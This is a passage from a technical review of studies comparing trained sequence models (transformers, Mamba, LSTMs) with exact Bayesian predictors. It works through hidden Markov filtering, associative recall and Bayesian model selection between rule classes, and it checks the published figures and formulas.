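The match is looser for regression, where the transformer's KL divergence from the posterior predictive was 0.034 nats. Once the examples have left little uncertainty about the weights, that divergence corresponds to an error in the predicted mean of about 0.13, or a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. The feedforward network's divergence was 0.22 nats.

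The table compares the four designs on the other three tasks. "Close" means that Agarwal and colleagues count the design as a success on that task.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, entropy error | 0.003 bits | close | close | 1.85 bits |
| Hidden Markov models, entropy error | 0.049 bits | 0.024 bits | 0.41 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Associative recall, accuracy | 100% | 97.8% | 0.5% | failed |

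Some of these figures vary within the paper. Mamba's hidden Markov error is 0.024 bits in one place and 0.027 in another, and the transformer's permutation error also appears as 0.007 bits. These differences don't affect the ranking, but the difference between the transformer's two hidden Markov scores does.

### Two scores for one task

In the comparison, the transformer's error on the hidden Markov task is 0.049 bits, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits that Agarwal and colleagues report elsewhere. They repeated the hidden Markov experiments with five random seeds and found almost identical error curves, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

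The paper calls the transformer in the comparison a smaller model, but lists it at 2.7 million parameters and the more accurate one at 2.68 million, so one of these counts may be wrong. It describes the more accurate network as having nine layers of width 256, each with a feedforward part of width 1,024, which makes about 7.1 million weights. If those dimensions are right, the other transformer was smaller, but the feedforward baseline, at 2.70 million parameters, was also much smaller than the network it was supposed to match.

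Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba tracks hidden states better than the transformer, but this is true only of the less accurate transformer. Mamba's error of 0.024 bits is about half that transformer's 0.049 bits, but 320 times the more accurate transformer's 0.000075 bits.

The reported total variation of 0.018 for this task also fits the larger error better, because deviations of that size would normally change the entropy by hundredths of a bit, not by less than a ten-thousandth.

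The paper does not make clear whether the target was the next observation or the current hidden state, but the scores of the failed networks suggest it was probably the hidden state. Under the uniform Dirichlet priors on the tables, a network that gave each of the five options a probability of 1/5 would have an entropy error of roughly 0.12 bits for the next observation, which is hard to predict even for the exact filter, and roughly 0.5 bits for the hidden state. The LSTM and the feedforward network scored about 0.4 bits. If the target were the next observation, that would be about three times the error of uniform guessing, which should not happen to a network trained on log loss.

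In that case, training must have included labels for the hidden states, because a network trained on observations alone would learn to predict observations. The log-loss argument still applies, with the state in place of the next symbol. However, the result is evidence about networks trained directly to filter, not about what networks learn from next-symbol prediction.

Hu, Liu and Jin (2024), in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs*, found that transformers learned to compute the posterior over hidden states for every hidden Markov model tested when the training data included the correct posterior at each step. When the transformers had to predict the next observation instead, they struggled on some of the models. In the hardest of these, the observations rarely revealed the hidden state, so most of each training sequence gave the network little to learn from.

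### Longer sequences and relabelled states

In one of two further tests to rule out templates, Agarwal and colleagues ran the transformer on longer sequences than it had trained on. This would expose a template tied to position, such as a separate stored computation for each of the 20 steps. The average error rose to 0.0125 bits for sequences of 30 observations and 0.0288 bits for 50. They say the error grows smoothly, with no jump after step 20, and call this strong evidence of a "position-independent recursive algorithm".

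The averages imply a sharper change. A filter uses only past observations, so its first 20 predictions in a longer sequence should be as accurate as in a 20-step sequence. If so, an average error of 0.0125 bits over 30 steps means that the last ten predictions have an average error of about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times the error within the training length. By the same calculation, the average error over steps 31 to 50 is about 0.053 bits. The increase could still be continuous, but much of it happens in the first ten steps beyond the training length.

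An error of 0.05 bits is still only about a tenth of the error of a network that had learned nothing. The transformer therefore keeps filtering fairly well beyond its training length, which it could not do with a template tied purely to position. This is puzzling, because Agarwal and colleagues say it uses learned absolute position embeddings, a separate trained vector for each position. Training on sequences of 20 observations would not give the vectors for later positions useful values.

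A close match to the exact posterior at the training length does not guarantee a close match on longer sequences. A variant with attention disabled in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 observations but 0.56 bits at 30.

The other test changes the numbering of the hidden states. Swapping states 2 and 5, for example, rearranges the rows and columns of the transition table and the rows of the emission table, but doesn't change the process that generates the symbols. A network that had learned patterns tied to particular state numbers, such as "state 2 usually lasts", should do worse after the swap. Agarwal and colleagues found that the transformer's error hardly changed.

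This test is less informative than it appears because the prior doesn't depend on how the states are numbered. A relabelled model is exactly as probable as the original, so it is effectively another draw from the training distribution. The average error over many models must therefore stay the same for any network, even one whose predictions depend on the numbering. Only the differences in error between individual models and their relabelled versions are informative, and these can't be large if nearly all errors are already tiny.

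A stronger version would make the numbering matter in training. For example, state 2 could persist for longer than the others in every training model, and state 5 could do so in the test. The correct posterior would still be easy to compute, because the exact filter needs only the new tables, which the header provides. A network that had learned to expect state 2 to persist longer would make mistakes.

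### Does inference divide into three abilities?

Agarwal and colleagues explain the differences between designs by dividing inference into three abilities they call primitives. Belief accumulation means adding up evidence about something fixed, such as which outputs a permutation has already used. Belief transport means updating a belief as the hidden state changes, as in a hidden Markov model. Random-access binding means retrieving an item by its content, as in associative recall. They conclude that transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two but struggles with the third, LSTMs have only the first, and feedforward networks have none.

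This division usefully describes what the tasks require, but it comes from the same few results that it explains. It still needs to predict new ones. Repeated inputs in the permutation task offer a test because they require lookup, so an LSTM that can only accumulate evidence should succeed on new inputs and fail on repeated ones.

The LSTM's recall score is hard to reconcile with the theory. Agarwal and colleagues describe its accuracy of 0.5% as chance level, which implies about 200 possible targets. But the correct answer is always one of the targets in the context, so with 16 pairs, a network that stored only which targets had appeared could guess among them and be right about 6% of the time. Some passages of the paper mention 64 pairs, which would lower the figure to 1.6%. Storing a set of symbols is the same kind of accumulation that the LSTM supposedly managed on permutations. Its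 recall score therefore suggests that training failed more generally, rather than that the network lacked only the ability to retrieve by content.

Other experiments contradict the claim that LSTMs cannot handle a changing hidden state. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, the task was to predict flips of a coin whose bias changed at unknown times. An exact predictor has to consider when the changes may have occurred and discount flips from before the latest one. Over 10,000 sequences of 256 flips, an LSTM had about the same total excess log loss as the exact predictor. It also did better than a strong Bayesian predictor with the wrong prior over when the bias changes.

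Hu and colleagues compared transformers with a simple recurrent network without gates. The recurrent network trained faster and reached lower error on all their hidden Markov tasks, including computing the posterior over hidden states. Agarwal and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking for LSTMs and transformers.

Hu and colleagues generated five million training sequences of 120 symbols from a single hidden Markov model, so their networks could store its tables in their weights. The networks of Agarwal and colleagues received new tables in the header of each sequence and had to look up the relevant entries at every step. Their LSTM may therefore have failed at retrieving table entries rather than at updating its belief. Training it on one fixed hidden Markov model would distinguish these explanations. If it then succeeded, that would show that Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov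 task tests retrieval as well as transport.

### What one training recipe can show

A successful run proves that a design can learn a task, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that it can't, because another learning rate, initialisation or training length might have worked. For example, Mamba needed 2.5 times as many passes through the data as the transformer to reach 97.8% on associative recall.

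*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) found that the learning rate can determine whether a recurrent model solves a recall task at all. The study repeated earlier experiments with a more careful search over learning rates. Mamba, which had seemed to struggle with long sequences, could then solve the task at relatively small sizes.

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) reports results for Mamba-2, a later version, from five training runs at each learning rate. Its average recall was 0.867 at a learning rate of 0.001, 0.955 at 0.003 and 0.606 at 0.01, where two of the five runs collapsed. A researcher who tried only the highest rate would have seriously underestimated the design. Even at its best rate, though, Mamba-2 scored slightly below a modified recurrent network, which reached 1.000 at its own best rate.

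*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how many facts a Mamba model of given dimensions can retrieve accurately, and from how large a vocabulary. The theory applies to a simplified linear version, but its predictions closely match experiments with full models. A score of 97.8% on one task could therefore reflect a memory limit, incomplete training or both, and does not show that Mamba lacks a general ability to retrieve by content.

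On other tasks, Hu and colleagues found that transformers were more sensitive than their recurrent networks to training settings and to the order of training examples. The same training recipe can therefore favour one design on recall and another on filtering.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge much of this, saying that their conclusions describe what each design achieved under standard training, "not absolute capability limits", and that a broader search might narrow the gaps. But they omit this qualification in their closing summary, where they list which primitives each design "realizes". In an earlier version, they stated that the feedforward networks' failures could not be due to optimisation, data or capacity.

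The interpretation of those failures depends on the feedforward network's input, which is described both as the whole context and as one position at a time. If the network processed each position separately, it could not have succeeded. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* proves that a model whose predictions ignore earlier symbols cannot, in general, approach the Bayesian predictor, however many parameters it has. The failure would then show only that the task requires some access to the past, not that it requires attention. The recurrent networks' success on permutations is evidence that attention isn't necessary.

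The regression score suggests that the feedforward network received the examples, at least in that task. With standard Gaussian inputs, a predictor that ignored them would have a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats once the examples had largely determined the weights. An average of 0.22 nats is hard to reach without using the examples, unless most of the scored predictions came after only one or two of them. If the network received the whole context, it was far less accurate than the transformer but still learned something about the weights, and it would be too strong to conclude that feedforward networks fail uniformly.

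Researchers need a proof or a much wider search to support a claim that a design cannot do a task. The search should cover several learning rates, sizes and training lengths for each design, with enough seeds to show how often training collapses. It should also give every design the same information.

### Other comparisons with exact predictors

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, studied noiseless regressions with ten weights. In one experiment, the first weight was either 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine came from a standard Gaussian distribution. The posterior mean is then an average of two estimates, one for each value of the first weight, weighted by the posterior probabilities of those values.

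Suppose the first input coordinate is 1, the squares of the other nine add up to 9, and the output is 3. After this single example, a first weight of 3 is about 7.4 times as likely as −3, so its posterior probability is 0.88. The posterior mean of the first weight is therefore 3 × 0.88 − 3 × 0.12, or about 2.3. A network that used only the more likely value would use 3 instead.

Panwar and colleagues checked the network's estimate of the weights as well as its error. They had it predict outputs for 20 new inputs after seeing the same examples, then solved for the weights its predictions implied. These weights were almost identical to the posterior mean at every prompt length they tested. This is stronger evidence than a matching average error, because two predictors can have the same average error and still disagree about individual inputs. The comparison did not test the network's uncertainty,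 because the network produced only a single number for each input.

The networks also reflected the prior in their training data. A network trained on sums of waves with all frequencies equally common showed no preference for low frequencies. When low frequencies were more common in training, the network favoured them after a few examples and stopped favouring them as further examples ruled them out. This is how a Bayesian predictor should behave under each prior.

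Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, tested a transformer on a different kind of inference, called empirical Bayes. The transformer received a list of counts, each generated from its own hidden rate, and had to estimate all the rates. The rates came from a distribution that was also hidden, so every count contained some information about the others. To make the exact answer computable, they trained the network on 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions of rates.

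The distributions were chosen so that even the exact Bayesian estimator did noticeably worse than an observer who knew the true distribution. Otherwise, the network might have come close to the exact estimator only because both were close to the truth. The network's distance from the exact estimator was much smaller than the estimator's excess error relative to that observer. With so few distributions, this shows that the network matches the memorising predictor, but it is not evidence about new distributions.

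Cannella and colleagues then gave the network longer lists than it had seen in training. Its answers no longer matched the exact posterior. Instead, they closely matched a fractional posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power before Bayes' rule is applied:

fractional posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α ≈ training length / test length

The transformer treats a long list as if it contained only as much evidence as a training list. It has no information about position, and its attention layers take weighted averages, so its answers depend on the proportions of different counts in the list but not on the list's length.

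For example, suppose that a network of this kind learned to predict a coin with a uniform prior perfectly after four flips, and is then given eight flips, six of them heads. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is 7/10. With α = 1/2, the network treats the eight flips as three heads and one tail, and predicts 2/3. It also predicts 2/3 after 75 heads in 100 flips, when the correct probability is 0.745.

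The network's predictions on longer sequences are therefore reasonable, but it has stopped updating on additional evidence. The average error can stay low beyond the training length even when this happens. Tasks like the coin, where the posterior keeps narrowing, reveal the fault better than hidden Markov models, where uncertainty about the current state soon levels off.

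## Can the method test the choice between kinds of rule?

In most of the tasks so far, the kind of rule is known in advance. A network that sees pairs from a permutation has to work out which permutation produced them, but not whether some simpler kind of rule did. Bayesian model selection treats the kind of rule as unknown too, putting a prior on the possible kinds and updating it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive.

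Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on two classes of Markov chain, one where the next symbol depends on the previous symbol and one where it depends on the previous three. The second class can reproduce any chain in the first, so the first is never strictly necessary. Even so, when a test sequence came from the first class, the network predicted from the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of symbols. The paper mainly compared the network's predictions with such frequencies, not with an exact posterior over the two classes.

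Dalal and colleagues made the exact comparison in July 2026. Their program picks one of two classes with equal probability, then picks a rule uniformly from that class. They believe this is the first controlled test of model selection with a closed-form answer. The regressions of Panwar and colleagues, in which the first weight was either 3 or −3, came close to such a test because they also had an exact posterior over two alternatives.

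### Rotations against all permutations

A rotation of 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15, adds a fixed shift to its input and wraps around to 0 after 15. With a shift of 5, for example, 3 maps to 8 and 14 maps to 3. There are 16 rotations, and the competing class contains all 16! permutations, about 2.1 × 10¹³.

Suppose a sequence begins 3→8, 14→3, 0→5. Only one of the 16 rotations gives these outputs, so the rotation class assigns them a probability of 1/16. The permutation class assigns them 1/16 × 1/15 × 1/14 = 1/3,360. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is 210. Since the classes started out equally likely, the probability of a rotation is now 210/211, or about 0.995.

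| Consistent pairs | Bayes factor for rotation | Probability of rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 0.9996 |

The first pair gives no evidence for choosing between a rotation and a random permutation, because every pair fits exactly one rotation. A random permutation has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same shift at the second pair. If a pair does not fit that shift, the probability of a rotation drops to zero.

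The calculation favours rotations because they allow few outcomes and so give each one a higher probability. This is the Bayesian form of Occam's razor, and it arises here without any explicit preference for simple rules.

The posterior predictive averages the two classes' predictions, weighted by each class's posterior probability. After 3→8 and 14→3, a rotation must map 0 to 5, while a random permutation could map it to any of the 14 unused outputs. The probability of 5 is therefore 0.9375 + 0.0625/14 = 0.942, and each of the other 13 unused outputs has probability 0.0045.

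To read a class probability off a network's prediction, Dalal and colleagues run this calculation backwards. Let q be the probability that the network gives to the rotation's output, and let m be the number of unused outputs. If the network mixes the classes correctly, q = P + (1 − P)/m, where P is its probability of a rotation. Solving for P gives

P = (q − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A q of 0.942 recovers P = 0.938. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the unused outputs has q = 1/m, so P = 0.

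The result is a rescaled output probability and doesn't measure anything inside the network. A network that assigned probability 0.942 to the correct output and the remaining 0.058 to an output that had already appeared would get the same P. The formula also magnifies errors in q late in the sequence, doubling them when two unused outputs are left. A class probability is therefore useful only alongside a measure of the whole prediction.

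### Rules that undo themselves

An involution is a rule that maps B to A whenever it maps A to B. The involutions in this experiment never map a symbol to itself, so each one sorts the 16 symbols into eight pairs. There are 15 × 13 × 11 × … × 1 = 2,027,025 such involutions. The competing class is again all permutations.

Queries provide two kinds of evidence, depending on whether they ask about a new symbol or one that has already appeared as an output. The second kind is called a return query here. After A→B, an involution must map B to A, while a random permutation could map B to any unused output. The table shows one sequence in which every answer fits an involution.

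| Step | Query | Probability of the answer, involution | Probability of the answer, permutation | Bayes factor so far | Probability of involution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new symbol | 1/15 | 1/16 | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 2 | new symbol | 1/13 | 1/15 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 3 | return | 1 | 1/14 | 17.2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | new symbol | 1/11 | 1/13 | 20.4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | return | 1 | 1/12 | 244 | 0.996 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from the two return queries. New symbols contribute a little because an involution leaves them slightly fewer possible partners.

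Any of three observations immediately rules out an involution: a wrong answer to a return query, a symbol that maps to itself, or a new symbol that maps to an earlier input. For example, an involution that maps A to B can't also map C to A, because A's partner is B.

### What the scores compare

Dalal and colleagues trained their main networks, transformers with 2.8 million parameters, from scratch. In some experiments every symbol kept its meaning throughout training, while in others the program reshuffled the symbols for every sequence. When the symbols were reshuffled, a header for rotations listed them in their current order so the correct answer could still be calculated. Involutions need no header because they do not depend on any order.

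| Task | Symbols | Entropy error (bits) | Error in class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involutions | fixed | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Involutions | reshuffled | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Rotations | fixed integers | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Rotations | fixed relabelling | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Rotations | reshuffled, with header | 1.28 | 0.92 |

With fixed symbols, the networks can clearly choose between classes. When a pair contradicted the rotation after several that fitted it, the network's uncertainty jumped in a single step, as it should. (The same study also tried involutions on commercial language models, which were much less accurate.)

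Dalal and colleagues treat the difference between 0.011 bits for involutions and 0.12 bits for rotations as a difference in difficulty. The fixed relabelling experiment casts doubt on this. The program renamed the integers once and kept the new names throughout training. A network that starts with a random internal vector for each symbol has no information that "7" is a number, so the original and relabelled versions are the same task for it. Yet the original scored 0.12 bits and the relabelled version scored 0.009.

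The team also trained networks on a third version of the task, which is harder to recognise. Its rules have the form cx modulo 17, for inputs from 1 to 16, and the networks reached 0.03 bits. Every number from 1 to 16 is a power of 3 modulo 17, so multiplying by c adds a fixed amount to the exponent. The 16 multiplication rules are therefore the 16 rotations with the numbers relabelled.

Much of the variation seems to come from training, since three scores for one task fell between 0.009 and 0.12 bits. Without a special schedule, the rotation network only eliminated used outputs for 80,000 steps, then suddenly learned to recognise rotations. A network with 25 million parameters reached 0.008 bits in one experiment but was still at 0.097 bits after 436,000 steps in another. The involution networks also trained for twice as many steps as the standard rotation network.

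The two involution scores also come from the same task, because renaming the symbols does not change the distribution of sequences, as with the relabelled hidden Markov models. Apart from luck in training, success with fixed involutions therefore guaranteed success with reshuffled ones, which Dalal and colleagues call their central result. The scores still show that a network can learn this task. Dalal and colleagues suggest that attention finds where the queried symbol appeared as an output and retrieves the input that produced it, but they did not look for this circuit.

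### What the failure with reshuffled symbols shows

Under Bayes' rule, renaming the symbols in both the data and the rules leaves every posterior probability the same. With the header, an exact predictor can find a pair's two symbols in the list, count the places between them, and move the same number of places from the next input. Its error would be zero whether the symbols were fixed or reshuffled.

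The trained network's error was 1.28 bits, almost exactly the 1.275 bits that a predictor would get by spreading its probability evenly over the unused outputs. The network had apparently learned only to rule out outputs already used. Replacing the header with a random one, or removing it, did not change the network's error.

Larger networks did hardly any better. Networks with 25, 152 and 316 million parameters had errors of 1.20, 1.19 and 1.17 bits. If each test used 1,000 sequences, as in the involution experiment, two tests of the same network would typically differ by about 0.05 bits, so the improvement is slight at best. Training the 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps did not help either.

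Dalal and colleagues also varied the number of symbols and report failure every time. With 32 and 64 symbols, the errors were 1.84 and 2.30 bits, close to the 1.78 and 2.29 bits that elimination would give. With eight symbols, the error was 0.63 bits, below the 0.74 bits that elimination would give, so these networks learned something about rotations. But eight symbols have only 40,320 possible orders, and each would occur about 240 times in the standard training schedule, so the networks may have memorised some of them.

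In two further experiments, networks easily learned to read the header but had difficulty combining it with addition. One network only had to use the header to translate reshuffled symbols back into integers, and it reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another, which had to find the symbol a given number of places further along, reached only 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

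The network trained on fixed symbols has therefore learned a computation tied to those symbols. The 25-million-parameter network chose between rotations and permutations almost perfectly on integers, with an error of 0.008 bits, but could not do so at all on reshuffled sequences, where its error was 1.42 bits. This is strong evidence that it did not learn a general procedure for Bayesian model selection. It is weaker evidence about what transformers could learn, because the networks trained on reshuffled symbols were all trained in much the same way.

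*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-layer transformer on a related task in which symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next. Each sequence contained up to 200 facts of the form "x combined with y gives z", many of them from addition modulo a number between 3 and 10. The transformer was almost perfectly accurate, even when the context contained neither the fact being tested nor the same fact with x and y swapped.

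It managed this largely without arithmetic. Todd and colleagues found that it copied answers from matching facts, recognised the element that leaves others unchanged (zero, in addition), and eliminated answers that the other facts ruled out. These are comparisons between symbols, like those that involutions require. The result fits Dalal and colleagues' distinction between relational and arithmetic rules, but it also shows that a problem about addition can be relational if the context contains enough examples. A header that states the order only once may be much harder to use than 200 facts.

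### Affine rules and polynomials

The networks failed on affine rules (ax + b modulo 17) and on polynomials of degree two to five, even with fixed symbols. Their entropy errors ranged from 1.05 to 1.42 bits, and their errors in the class probability ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. On affine rules, their entropy error was 1.11 bits. Elimination alone would give an error of 1.12 or 1.20 bits, depending on whether the average includes the seventeenth answer, which is certain.

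Dalal and colleagues' explanation that modular division is too hard to learn conflicts with their own success on cx modulo 17. A network that sees 2→6 has to divide 6 by 2 to find c, but if the symbols are fixed, it can avoid division by learning to relabel numbers by their exponents, which turns multiplication into addition. No relabelling turns affine rules into addition alone, because they combine multiplication with addition. This combination is more likely to be the obstacle than division itself.

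Dalal and colleagues do not claim that affine rules are impossible to learn. They did not try longer training or the gradual schedule, which starts with 95% rotations and lowers the share to 50%. That schedule had made learning rotations about five times as fast. Longer training might also help, because a rotation network would have looked like a complete failure too if its training had stopped after 70,000 steps.

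Earlier work suggests that such aids can be decisive. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on rules of the form ax + by modulo 29, where a and b are hidden. An affine rule is the special case in which y is always 1. When trained on enough rules, the networks correctly predicted outputs for pairs of a and b absent from training. In the smallest networks that succeeded, the internal vectors for the numbers were arranged by exponent, which makes multiplication easy.

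This worked only with carefully structured training. He and colleagues chose the training rules in groups of four that shared values of a and b. Every batch contained each rule equally often, with the same inputs in the same positions. Without these balanced batches, they could not get the networks to train. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, reused the tasks and the batch design. Their networks handled new rules on new inputs only with the largest sets of training rules, and only if the share of inputs used in training was right. Neither study included a competing class of rules, so the two studies show that networks can infer rules of this kind, but not that networks can choose between affine rules and permutations.

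A result on random-number generators comes from a different test, though it looks even closer. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained networks on sequences in which each number is ax + c modulo m, where x is the previous number. A single-layer network could predict sequences with new values of a and c when m was 2,048. Because 2,048 is a power of two, the last binary digit of the numbers repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on. The network copied these digits from earlier in the sequence, a shortcut that doesn't exist when the modulus is prime and the inputs are in random order.

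The follow-up, *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025), is more relevant to training aids. It studied more complicated generators and found that training stalled for moduli above about a million unless it included data from smaller moduli. A researcher who had tried only the large moduli would have concluded that the network could not learn the task.

No quadratic modulo 17 is a permutation, because it takes the same value at equal distances on either side of its axis. An output must therefore repeat within ten different inputs. A repeat rules out every permutation, and noticing it takes no arithmetic. The published formulas cover only contexts without repeats, and it is unclear whether the training sequences contained repeated outputs. If they did, the class error of 0.88 for quadratics is hard to explain by the difficulty of polynomial arithmetic.

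### Checking the Bayes factor by counting

The published Bayes factor for affine rules is slightly wrong. Exactly one of the 272 affine rules fits two pairs with different inputs and different outputs, so the affine class gives the two outputs a probability of 1/272. The permutation class gives them 1/17 × 1/16, which is also 1/272. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, but Dalal and colleagues' formula gives 16/17. Their expression for the number of polynomials that pass through the observed points is valid only for up to d points, where d is the degree, but they apply it to d + 1.

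The mistake is obvious with modulus 3, where the six affine rules are the same as the six permutations of three symbols. No evidence could favour one class over the other, yet the formula gives a Bayes factor of 2/3 after two pairs.

A theorem of Alan Turing's, which *A Good check on the Bayes factor* recommends for such purposes, also exposes it. The theorem states that the Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1 over the data that the true hypothesis produces. If the permutation class is true, the Bayes factor for affine rules must therefore be 1, because it is the same for every possible context of two pairs.

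This error cannot explain the networks' failure. It lowers the probability of an affine rule after two pairs from 0.5 to 0.485 and would change the average entropy error by about 0.005 bits, compared with a measured error of 1.11 bits. Training also doesn't use the formula, and the team's code may use the correct value.

For a successful network, however, a mistake of 0.005 bits in the reference can matter, because it is as large as the entire error reported for the 152-million-parameter network on rotations. It could make an exact network look imperfect or hide a real error.

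Researchers can catch such mistakes by brute force on a small version of the task. With modulus 5 there are only 20 affine rules and 120 permutations, so a short program can list them all, discard those that contradict a context, and compare the resulting probabilities with the formula's. The same check would be useful for involutions. Dalal and colleagues list only two of the three observations that rule out an involution, leaving out C→A after A→B. Code with the same omission would give the wrong posterior for one random permutation in 16 as early as the second pair.

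### How much evidence does the network have to weigh?

In the involution experiment, the queries always came in the same order, two new symbols and then a return query. This order does not bias the reference posterior, because the program chooses each query using only what the network has already seen. But it makes the class probability easy to predict. As long as nothing has refuted the involution, its probability is 0.552 before the answer to the first return query, 0.964 before the second and 0.999 before the third, whatever the symbols are.

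A network could therefore store a few numbers, one per position, and check for contradictions. This weakens the earlier argument that the network must update a count of possibilities as each pair arrives, because the position in the sequence already gives the count. Dalal and colleagues propose randomising the order in future work, which would force the network to track how many return queries it had seen.

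The same team bases its strongest claim on a comparison between involutions and 3-cycles (rules that send A to B, B to C and C back to A). With 12 symbols there are 10,395 involutions and 246,400 rules made entirely of 3-cycles, and no rule belongs to both classes. The network therefore cannot succeed by preferring the smaller class until the evidence excludes it. The error in the class probability was only 0.001, which the team describes as evidence of "genuine Bayesian model selection".

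A single return query shows whether the rule is an involution or a 3-cycle. After A→B, the query B has the answer A if the rule is an involution and some other answer if it is a 3-cycle. The probability of an involution is 0.53 in 95% of sequences before that answer, and exactly 0 or 1 afterwards. A network can therefore get almost every class probability right by learning the number 0.53 and checking the answer to the first return query, without having to weigh a large body of mixed evidence.

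The entropy error in this experiment was 0.077 bits, several times the error for involutions against permutations. Recognising the class is easy here, but the predictions that follow are harder. To complete a 3-cycle after A→B and B→C, for instance, the network has to trace C back through B to A, which takes two lookups instead of one.

A better test would use classes that the evidence separates gradually. Urns and Markov chains would work, because the exact probability of a sequence is known for both. In the earlier Markov-chain example, the sequence was A, B, A, A, B, A. If an urn and a chain are equally likely at the start, then given the first symbol, the urn assigns the other five a probability of 2/105 and the chain assigns them 1/36. The probability that a chain produced the sequence is therefore 0.59, and the next symbol is A with probability 0.49, between the chain's 2/5 and the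 urn's 5/8. Each further symbol would shift these numbers by an amount that depends on the counts so far, so a network could not match them with one stored number per position.

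## Can other priors or other computations give the same predictions?

A uniform prior over a coin's bias gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flip, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads. A prior that allows only two equally likely coins, with biases of 1/2 ± 1/√12 (about 0.211 and 0.789), gives exactly the same three probabilities.

| Flips so far | Heads next, uniform prior | Heads next, two coins |
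|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| heads, heads | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| heads, tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| heads, heads, heads | 0.8 | 0.778 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.6 | 0.667 |

The two priors give the same predictions after every context of up to two flips, but very different posteriors over the coin's bias. After two heads, the uniform prior gives a 27% probability that the bias is above 0.9. The two-coin prior rules out such a bias and gives a 93% probability that the coin is the one with bias 0.789.

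### What short contexts leave open

The kth moment of a prior is the average of θᵏ, which is the probability that the first k flips are all heads. After k heads, the probability of another head is therefore the (k + 1)th moment divided by the kth. Predictions after contexts that include tails can also be computed from the moments, because θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ expands into powers of θ no higher than h + t.

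Predictions on all contexts of up to N flips depend only on the first N + 1 moments of the prior. The uniform prior and the two-coin prior share their first three moments, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Their fourth moments are 1/5 and 7/36, so their predictions first differ after three flips.

Gaussian quadrature, a standard method for replacing an integral with a short weighted sum, extends the example. With m coins, we can choose the m biases and m prior probabilities to match the first 2m − 1 moments of the uniform prior. The coins then give the same predictions as the uniform prior after up to 2m − 2 flips. Three coins with biases of 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 and prior probabilities of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18 give the same predictions after up to four flips, and 11 coins can do so after up to 20.

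In the 20-flip coin episodes of Mikulik and colleagues, a predictor that considered only 11 fixed coin biases, weighted correctly, would have made the same predictions as the exact posterior. Their networks trained on freshly drawn biases, so there is no particular reason to expect that the networks settled on those 11, but the networks' predictions don't rule it out.

Testing on longer contexts narrows the range of priors that could give the same predictions. Because a bias must lie between 0 and 1, only one prior could match the predictions exactly at every length. A real test has a maximum length and allows some error, so a range of priors always remains possible.

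For permutations of 20 symbols, multiplying the probabilities that a predictor gives to all 19 answers yields its prior probability for that permutation, so an exact match at every query fixes the prior. Different priors can still give the same predictions at the early queries. For example, one set of 6,840 permutations (a sharply 3-transitive group) contains exactly one member for every way of assigning different outputs to any three inputs. A uniform prior over this set gives the same predictions at the first three queries as a uniform prior over all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ permutations, but it is certain of the answer at the fourth.

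### Sampling a network's implicit prior

Aswadi and colleagues propose a way to find out which prior a trained network behaves as if it had. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, comes from Bayesian statistics and needs only the network's predictions:

1. Give the network a context, which may be empty.
2. Draw the next symbol at random from the network's own prediction, and add it to the context.
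3. Repeat until the sequence is long.
4. Estimate the latent task from the whole sequence, for example by the share of heads.
5. Return to the original context, generate another sequence, and collect the estimates.

The estimates are approximate draws from the network's implicit posterior given the original context, or from its implicit prior if that context is empty.

The method produces sequences whose shares of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is applied to the exact predictor for a uniform prior. With the two-coin predictor, the shares fall near 0.211 and 0.789. Chance scatters them around those two values by only about 0.02 with 450 flips per sequence, so the two predictors are easy to tell apart.

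A random sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its symbols. By de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of coin flips is equivalent to drawing a bias from some prior and then repeatedly flipping a coin with that bias. The long-run share of heads equals the bias, so the distribution of that share is the prior. A network that generates exchangeable sequences therefore has one definite implicit prior, even if nothing in its weights looks like a list of biases.

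For Markov chains, Aswadi and colleagues use a version of the theorem by Diaconis and Freedman. It applies when a sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and on how often each transition occurs, and when the chain keeps returning to every symbol. The long-run transition frequencies then take the place of the share of heads. In regression, the researcher supplies new random inputs, the network supplies the outputs, and the researcher estimates the weights by least squares.

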